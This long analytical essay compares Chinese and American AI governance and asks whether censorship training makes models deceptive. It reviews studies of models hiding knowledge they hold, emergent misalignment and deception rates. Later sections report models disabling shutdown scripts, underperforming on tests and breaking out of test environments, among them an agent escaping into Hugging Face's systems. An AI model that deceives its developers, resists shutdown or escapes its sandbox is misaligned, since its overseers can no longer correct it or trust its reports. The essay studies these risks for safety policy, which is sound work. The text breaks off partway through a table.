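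Chinese officials can already inspect and suspend chatbots and other public AI services, and companies already employ people who filter data, write hostile test questions and monitor use. If China's leaders became worried about a public model, they could plausibly use this system without waiting for a new law. But a new standard under the Interim Measures would not apply to a model that a laboratory used only for its own research. To cover such a model, the government would have to remove the exemption in Article 2 or rely on other powers, such as the new ethics reviews.

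Not all the skills used to censor AI models would transfer to keeping them under human control. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the main expertise of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is in controlling online content, and a censor may see nothing wrong with a deceptive model that follows the party line.

For large developers, the direct burden of political work looks fairly small, which weakens the pessimistic reading that it takes up the effort safety needs. A related standard on data annotation requires at least 200 training examples for each risk, or 6,200 for all 31, according to AI Safety in China. The final version also cut the share of annotations that must concern safety from 30 per cent in the draft to 3 per cent. A company with the money to train a frontier model can afford to meet these requirements.

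Officials' time may be scarcer. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that regulators had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign also led the makers of major chatbots to tighten their review of training data and answers. It targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. These are mostly reasonable things to police, but none involves an AI system working against its developers.

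Officials may also mistake a politically acceptable model for a safe one. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears throughout these rules, can mean either safety or security, and a company can pass its *anquan* assessment without testing for deception. In the earlier example, an engineer's model twice altered a log file. The Interim Measures require her company to report illegal content, but an altered log file isn't illegal content. Her managers could cite a signed assessment and a successful filing as proof that the model was safe, and they might believe it themselves.

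The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) worries instead that China's AI rules are too lenient. She argues that they offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth, and that regulation could lag behind the technology until accidents or even disasters happen. Later events partly support her view. The annotation requirement shrank, and the final rules on AI companions were softer than the draft in most respects, though stricter on children. If she is right, dropping the political rules would not by itself lead Beijing to regulate the risk of losing control of AI, because the main obstacle would be its reluctance to slow the industry.

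So far, the political-content rules have probably helped the government stop a public AI service more than they have helped anyone notice misalignment. That could change. A TC260 report on AI agents proposes eight new standards and includes limits on how autonomously agents may act. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework also discusses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

### Political demands in democracies

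Democratic governments also care what AI models say about politics. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, so its idea of neutrality is contested.

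In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay the costs of shutting the model down.

These rules are far narrower than China's because they cover only what the government buys. A company can refuse to sell to the government and still offer the same model to everyone else, and it can criticise the rules publicly or challenge them in court. A Chinese company that refuses to comply cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public. But American developers would rather not train a separate model for one customer, so a large enough government contract could influence the version everyone uses.

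Political priorities can also change what an American safety agency works on. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US AI Safety Institute had removed mentions of AI safety from its instructions to partner researchers and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The institute later became CAISI, which tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, so its work on dangerous abilities seems to have continued despite the change of language.

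India moved closer to the Chinese approach for two weeks in March 2024. After Google's chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the government told platforms to get its permission before releasing undertested AI models. Companies and investors objected loudly, and the government dropped the requirement.

The clearest difference is that some democracies also have binding rules aimed at loss of control. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act also binds developers of the most capable models, and the code of practice that companies may use to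 comply lists loss of control as a risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China adopt a similar requirement. However, California lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds, whereas Chinese regulators are used to setting the standard that models must meet.

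## Experiments on models trained to be politically compliant

A Chinese chatbot has to talk about China's history and political system without saying anything the rules forbid, even where its training data contradict the official version. One worry is that training a model to deny or withhold what it has learned will teach it a general habit of deception. A model with that habit might lie to its developers about its own mistakes, or its real goals might become harder to read. For this censorship–deception hypothesis to be right, five things must be true:

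1. The developer changes the model itself and doesn't just put a filter in front of it.
2. The model still knows the facts that it no longer states.
3. The training rewards misleading answers as well as open refusals.
4. The model learns something broader than what to say about Tiananmen Square, such as that pleasing whoever judges its answers matters more than telling the truth.
5. The broader habit affects what developers see when they test or monitor the model.

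The first three hold for at least some Chinese models. The evidence on the fourth is indirect, and there is hardly any on the fifth.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is good evidence on the first point. The American security company ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 with no outside filter. The model still refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

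The hypothesis seems most likely to fail at the fourth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) shapes what a model does more than what it believes. Training a model to lie may therefore produce a simple reflex rather than a deceptive strategy.

### Refusal, omission and false assertion

A model deceives the user when it omits the key facts or asserts something it has reason to think false. Refusing a question is not deceptive, because the model withholds information openly, and American models also refuse many requests.

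China's national standard encourages both kinds, because it includes some questions that a model must refuse and others that it must answer acceptably.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names between requests. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a democracy. Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

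When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English, by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. In late 2025, the American testing centre CAISI found a similar difference in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. English-language tests may therefore miss much of the behaviour that matters for the hypothesis.

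Omissions are harder to measure. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The service blocked 12. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the model's written reasoning contained the topic's keywords but its answer contained none. This happened with none of the 20 harmless topics they tested. They also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model to see what answer would naturally follow. For 52 of the topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in that answer but not in R1's own. Counting keywords is crude, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but the pattern is hard to explain as chance.

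Some answers are false. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes Chinese models disputing the premise of a question, leaving out key information or inventing facts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) had an AI judge score models' answers to 90 sensitive questions, excluding refusals. The judge rated answers as clearly deceptive 10.7 per cent of the time for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 3.7 per cent for the largest and 10.4 per cent for Kimi K3. It rated more than 80 per cent of every model's answers as neither clearly deceptive nor clearly honest.

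The rules produce refusals, evasions and outright lies, though outright lies seem to be the least common. This may be changing. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's May 2025 model gave stock official answers more consistently than any earlier version.

### What the models still know

A model that repeats propaganda because it has learned nothing else is mistaken rather than deceptive. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) showed that Chinese models have often learned accurate information as well. They wrote 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered worst, so their results show its least honest behaviour.

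A smaller Qwen3 model's answers contained 26 per cent of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question. After training in honesty that included nothing about the censored subjects, they contained 73 per cent, so the facts must already have been in the model. When the researchers showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored American model did.

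The concealment is shallow, which helps anyone trying to catch a deceptive model. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity also worked, even though the researchers had trained them on unrelated statements. But asking the smaller model whether its last answer had been inaccurate did not work. It answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often contained what its answer left out. A developer who reads a model's reasoning might notice a plan to deceive. That would become less likely if officials held the reasoning to the same rules as the answer, because developers would then have to train the model to reason in acceptable terms. This seems the most direct way political rules could make misalignment harder to notice, and it doesn't require the model to become more deceptive in general. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) already studies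 censorship within the reasoning of models derived from R1.

Even shallow concealment can be hard to remove. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried completely stopped the false answers.

### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike found an apparent political effect on programming, a non-political task. It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied a short description of the customer. With no description, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2 per cent when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page, while its website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

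CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have taught the model to write bad code for particular groups. It suggests that political training led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected the code it wrote. If so, this would be a real case of political training spreading to other behaviour.

The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it appears. The Tibet prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, which the baseline did not, so Tibet may not explain the whole increase. Each prompt produced 250 programs, of which roughly 48 were flawed for the baseline and 68 for the Tibet prompt. If the programs were independent, an increase that large would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of words, so one or two such increases would be unsurprising. However, CrowdStrike says that several politically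 sensitive terms gave statistically significant results, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

The explanation also fits poorly with results from a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this model often had even stronger biases in its code than R1, but Casademunt and colleagues decided not to use it in their experiments because it told far fewer political falsehoods. If lying about politics caused the bad code, the model that lies less should write better code for Tibet. Perhaps negative associations carry over from one model to another more easily than censorship does, but nobody has tested this.

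### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of unrelated questions, up from none, and said that AI should enslave humans.

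Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same bad code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that narrow training brings out a character the model could already play. In one Qwen model, suppressing one pattern of internal activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the pattern to a model with no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. The effect of political training might therefore depend on whether the model associates evasive answers with a liar or with a cautious official.

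The effect can include dishonesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Starting with a better-aligned model may not help, because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found emergent misalignment in all four of its models, including one that earlier training had made much better aligned.

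Developers may be able to avoid the problem, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented most of the misalignment. It appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, is well above that size.

Bad medical advice and insecure code are harmful in themselves, but a false statement about history may look harmless to a model. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) therefore comes closest to testing the effects of censorship. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model gave misaligned answers to 4 per cent of unrelated questions after training on slightly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60 per cent after training on the most absurd mathematics.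 In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers, the more misaligned it became.

They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. For one set of training examples, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained that way, those that still represented the true version more strongly internally tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one test and 0.77 on another.

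This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the censored Qwen3 models have also learned the truth but output something else. It implies that if a state kept the truth out of the training data, its model would be ignorant, but perhaps less deceptive than one that learned the truth and was then trained to lie.

The amount of data is also similar. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used 1,672 questions at each level of wrongness, and China's data annotation standard requires at least 1,600 examples for the eight risks that count as violations of socialist values. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on false answers, whereas a Chinese company mixes its political examples, many of which teach the model to refuse, with a great deal of ordinary training data. The researchers note that they did not test censorship, and they expect that training a model to withhold information may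 work differently.

Diluting harmful training data with other data may hide misalignment without removing it. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way looked normal on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the harmful data. A politically trained model might similarly behave well until a prompt mentioned Tibet. This would fit CrowdStrike's results, and a safety test with no political content would miss it.

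How a company teaches a model political compliance may matter as much as how much compliance it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models from the American company Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. The gains from training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, explaining what was right and why, carried over much better.

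If political training works the same way, training a model on approved answers may teach it little beyond those answers, which is reassuring because companies probably apply the rules this way now. But a developer that wanted a more reliable model might instead teach it the reasons behind the answers, for example that social stability matters more than telling people the truth. The model could then apply that principle to its developers too, and treat news of its own misbehaviour as destabilising.

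### Chinese and American models compared

Chinese models have so far not done noticeably worse than American ones on tests of deception, as they should if political training had a large effect on general honesty. The June 2026 LessWrong essay cites a comparison of open-weight models in which Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5 per cent. The only two American models, both from OpenAI, had rates of 47 and 59 per cent. The essay also cites LieCraft, a game with hidden roles in which Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived other players more successfully than any of the Chinese models did.

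LieCraft provides little evidence about the hypothesis because it measures how well a model can lie when the game requires it, not how readily it lies to the people in charge of it. The first comparison is more relevant, but two models from one company aren't enough to represent a country. Still, its results suggest that developers' other choices matter more than whether they had to satisfy Chinese censors.

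In *Telling FIBS*, the larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer clearly deceptive answers than the smaller ones. The larger models may be more honest, or they may just be better at giving slanted answers that the judge didn't count as clearly deceptive.

Chinese models have done badly on other safety tests. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Less effort on security at DeepSeek would explain this second result more simply than political compliance does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, although Z.ai has to follow the same political rules. Custom-made attacks still worked better on it than on leading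 American models.

Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is if regulators judge safety by counting refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. It then tested models on 50 accurate claims critical of China and concluded that censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories.

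Other kinds of training besides political censorship might also teach a model to misdescribe what it knows. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, which examines 115 models, makes this argument about training models to deny that they have preferences or experiences. If such denials spread to other topics, the problem would affect developers in democracies too. But an American company that discovered a harmful side effect could change the training, whereas Beijing requires Chinese companies to censor.

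### The missing experiment

Comparing finished Chinese and American models cannot isolate the effect of political training, because the models also differ in their data, size, safety training and much else. To isolate it, researchers would have to train several copies of one model, varying only the political training, and test them all for deception on other subjects. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

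| Copy | Extra training on political questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Truthful answers |
| 3 | Open refusals |
| 4 | Answers that omit the key facts |
| 5 | False answers that contradict what the model knows |
| 6 | The same false answers as part of a coherent false history |

The second copy would show whether extra training on politics changes the model even when the answers are true. If the third behaved like the second but the fifth lied more, the danger would come from stating falsehoods, and Beijing could reduce it by letting models refuse more questions. Political examples should make up a realistic share of the training, and some tests should mention sensitive subjects in case the model misbehaves only when they come up.

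The most useful tests would be about the model's own conduct. Researchers could let each copy make a mistake during a programming task, ask it what happened, and compare its answer with the record. They could also check whether its written reasoning still revealed what it had done.

This need not be expensive. Suppose the second copy lies about its mistakes 4 per cent of the time and the fifth 6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about

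(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

answers from each copy. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

Chinese laboratories are in the best position to run the experiment, since they have the real political training data and can save a copy of a model just before training on it. But a laboratory that found a harmful effect would have to tell the government that one of its requirements was making AI less safe.

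## What Chinese and American leaders say about losing control of AI

If a Chinese laboratory found that political training had made its model deceptive, the finding would matter only if the country's leaders took that kind of danger seriously. Judging by their public statements, they take it more seriously than the US president does. Xi Jinping has warned that people could lose control of AI, and since 2024 Chinese officials have published plans that discuss the risk. Donald Trump has called fears of human extinction a hoax. But leaders have many reasons for what they say, and some of the Chinese leaders' reasons would change if China took the lead in AI.

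### Three frameworks and the guidelines on agents

TC260, the standards committee that wrote China's tests for chatbots, has published three versions of a framework for AI safety under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It says that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The only measures it proposes for ethical risks are screening for discrimination and having emergency controls for AI in important sectors such as government.

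Their more useful proposal, elsewhere in the document, was to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability and to require safeguards from the design stage onwards. Such a rule could cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research, which the Interim Measures exempt.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters now warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent before it started seeking power. They also made preventing loss of control one of their governing principles. Sheehan and Singer note that the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and, in an appendix, called for humans to keep the final say at critical stages.

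TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, treats some of the danger as already real. It lists deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the risks of AI models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to control it.

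The break-in sounds like an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese officials could learn from that case because it became public in the United States. If China led in AI, its officials would depend more on Chinese laboratories to report such cases.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

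| Document | Date | Main addition on loss of control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | AI might one day try to seize control | No |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Emergency stops, and a principle of prevention | No |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Ability to block an agent and recover | Guidelines, not a law |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Reports of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers | No |

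China's rules on what chatbots may say about politics are compulsory, but its most detailed official guidance on loss of control is voluntary. The difference is smaller in practice. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark even though it isn't mandatory, so a Chinese company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

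### What Chinese leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. He also compared AI to a car whose driver needs to trust the brakes before pressing the accelerator. Victor Shih took Ding's talk of brakes as a sign of caution, but in the comparison brakes also allow the driver to go faster.

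At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that with AI advancing at a "staggering speed", countries must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. Two months later, version 3.0 repeated this list almost word for word. Chinese officials evidently paid attention to what Xi said about AI, but repeating the list doesn't show that they will build the systems he called for.

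The quotations from Ding and Xi appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would need China's agreement, so MIRI has a reason to look for signs of it. The collection is a useful record of what Chinese officials say at their most cooperative, but it doesn't show how often they say such things or what else they say.

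On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay in a government outlet that set out six main risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Chen also warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

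This is good evidence for one premise of the regime-fear argument, because the head of China's main intelligence agency openly described AI as a danger to the regime. But the American models he named would be dangerous because foreigners might use them against China. Shih described the same fear, that other people could use AI to take the party's power. A minister who thinks this way might well conclude that China needs stronger models of its own.

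### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

The same weekend, Chinese leaders had a chance to support a new proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development worldwide, which he said would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by warning about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

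Amodei's proposal was a poor test of whether Beijing's warnings are sincere, because he also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible and continued to support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese leader who truly feared losing control of AI could still have refused an offer that would leave China permanently behind. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government agreed on more than people might assume.

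The refusal does show that China's leaders were not worried enough about AI to accept a slowdown on bad terms, and they didn't offer a plan for one on better terms. They have mostly proposed international discussions, shared rules and better safeguards, which would let Chinese companies keep catching up.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, offered a different reason to keep going. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried American companies, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". If others in China share this view, they may become more cautious as they approach the lead, but they would have very little time left to act.

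### Trump and the September summit

Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax in the same month. Shortly before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Xi's stated opinion on losing control of AI is more cautious than Trump's, but an American president speaks for less of his country than Xi does. Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in its share prospectus, and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly discussed the threat with two Chinese scientists in April. Both could contradict Trump openly, and a later president may take a different view. In China, an official who thought Xi was wrong about AI would probably keep quiet, so Xi's opinion matters far more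 there. That favors China at present, but it would count against China if he or his successor decided that the danger was exaggerated.

Trump's position was also more complicated than the word "hoax" suggests. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a reason that someone who believed in the danger could also give. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

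There was no formal agreement on AI between the US and China (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries' dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

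The incident channel could help if a dangerous system spread across borders. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. She also points out that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

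Another weakness of the channel is that governments can share only what they know, so Beijing couldn't warn Washington about an incident that a Chinese laboratory had hidden from it. If Beijing did know, it would have a reason to stay silent, because a warning would show its main rival how capable its models were and that it had trouble controlling them. The leading state would have the most to reveal, so China might use the channel less if it were ahead than if it were behind. The United States has the same reason to stay silent now, although American journalists and researchers can sometimes report what their government doesn't.

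### Who the audience is

Officials may exaggerate their concern to please foreigners, so their audience matters. Ding spoke in Davos, and Xi spoke at an international conference and in the White House. Both had a reason to present China as a responsible power. Chen wrote for readers in China, and he stressed dangers to the regime and dangers from American models.

It is harder to tell whether the frameworks were written for foreign or domestic audiences. Thorbecke thinks version 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western audiences because TC260 also published it in English. Sheehan and Singer considered the same argument about version 2.0 and concluded that its main audience was domestic. The CAC released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Version 2.0 also gave Chinese officials and companies a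 list of standards to work on, and the first version had already led to some standards.

Sheehan and Singer have the stronger argument. TC260 had published the two earlier versions in English too, so a third translation is weak evidence of a new audience, and version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week. The text is mostly technical advice that would interest engineers more than diplomats. Some of it is diplomatic, though. As in 2024, it lists other countries' export controls as a threat to AI safety, probably in part to criticize Washington.

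If the frameworks are mainly domestic, they are better evidence of real concern than the speeches. Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 reflects a fear that AI could escape human control and "therefore the party's". This is very close to the regime-fear argument, and the two specialists reached it by reading what Chinese experts wrote for one another.

### What a trailing state gains by urging restraint

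China also has a strategic reason to talk about restraint, since it would benefit if the United States slowed down. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a country's leaders are seriously worried about losing control of AI. Worried leaders would warn about it in public with probability 0.9. If the country is behind, unworried leaders might do so with probability 0.7, because a warning costs them little and may slow the leader. After hearing a warning, the observer should put the chance that they are worried at

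0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The warning has barely changed the chance that the leaders are worried. If the country is ahead, unworried leaders have much less reason to give such a warning. If they would give one with probability 0.2, the same warning raises that chance to about 0.82.

These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. Xi has made all his statements about human control as the leader of a country that is behind in AI, and nobody can know whether he would say the same things if China were ahead. Trump already leads the country that is ahead, and his reluctance to add guardrails may show how leaders in that position tend to talk, whatever their form of government.

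Some of China's statements are harder to explain as a trailing state's attempt to slow its rival, because they are meant for a domestic audience. China has told its own developers how to build emergency stops, and a document for its regulators describes models that deceive their testers.

### Whether money and rules follow

Spending and binding rules are better evidence than speeches because they require leaders to give something up. China's system can turn advice into rules quickly. TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first framework four months after publishing it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. However, the standards from the draft plan in force by October 2025 included ones on labelling AI-generated content, which tells people that a machine made a video but doesn't stop an AI system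 from escaping human control.

Progress on loss of control has been slower partly because nobody knows how to test for it reliably, not only for lack of will. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, admitted that China still needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). It is mildly encouraging that an official said this on state media, since many officials in the earlier cases hid such gaps.

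Chinese government money has mostly gone to promoting AI rather than reducing its risks. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Version 3.0's drafters call promoting innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both its words and its actions. Washington does too, and the president says so more bluntly.

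### What researchers and the public think

Some of China's most prominent scientists worry about losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to MIRI, both help lead China's AI safety institute, so their views have some chance of reaching the government.

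Famous scientists may not be typical of their profession, and surveys of Chinese AI researchers on loss of control are scarce. The best-known international survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, but this is a worldwide figure and may not reflect the views of Chinese researchers. In the 2016 round, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74.

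Ordinary people in China seem much more optimistic about AI than Americans do. In 2019 the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll asked roughly 150,000 people in 142 countries whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Only 9 per cent of people in China expected mostly harm, compared with 47 per cent in North America. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

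Neither poll included a question about loss of control, and someone can find AI useful and still fear it. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, which Kuran would call preference falsification. In April 2023 YouGov asked American adults more directly how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Even that question doesn't isolate loss of control, since people could also end the human race by using AI as a weapon.

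All these polls predate the wave of warnings in September 2026, so opinion may have changed since. If the difference between the countries has lasted, a Chinese leader who wanted to stop a promising AI project could expect little public demand for a halt, and the decision would depend almost entirely on what he and his colleagues believed. An American president would have more public support, though this has not persuaded Trump so far. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

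## How Chinese developers and regulators have acted, compared with American ones

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Chinese developers have announced no similar pause in training, although one delayed a release. American companies also publish more about their tests and failures. These differences seem to count against the idea that an autocracy would be more careful, but Chinese companies have had fewer dangerous models to be careful with and do much of their work out of public view.

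### Safety plans

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The grades range from 0 to 4.3 and are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. A safety framework here means a published plan for handling models that become dangerous.

| Company | Home country | Overall score | Grade for existential safety | Safety framework | Published whistleblower policy |
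|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
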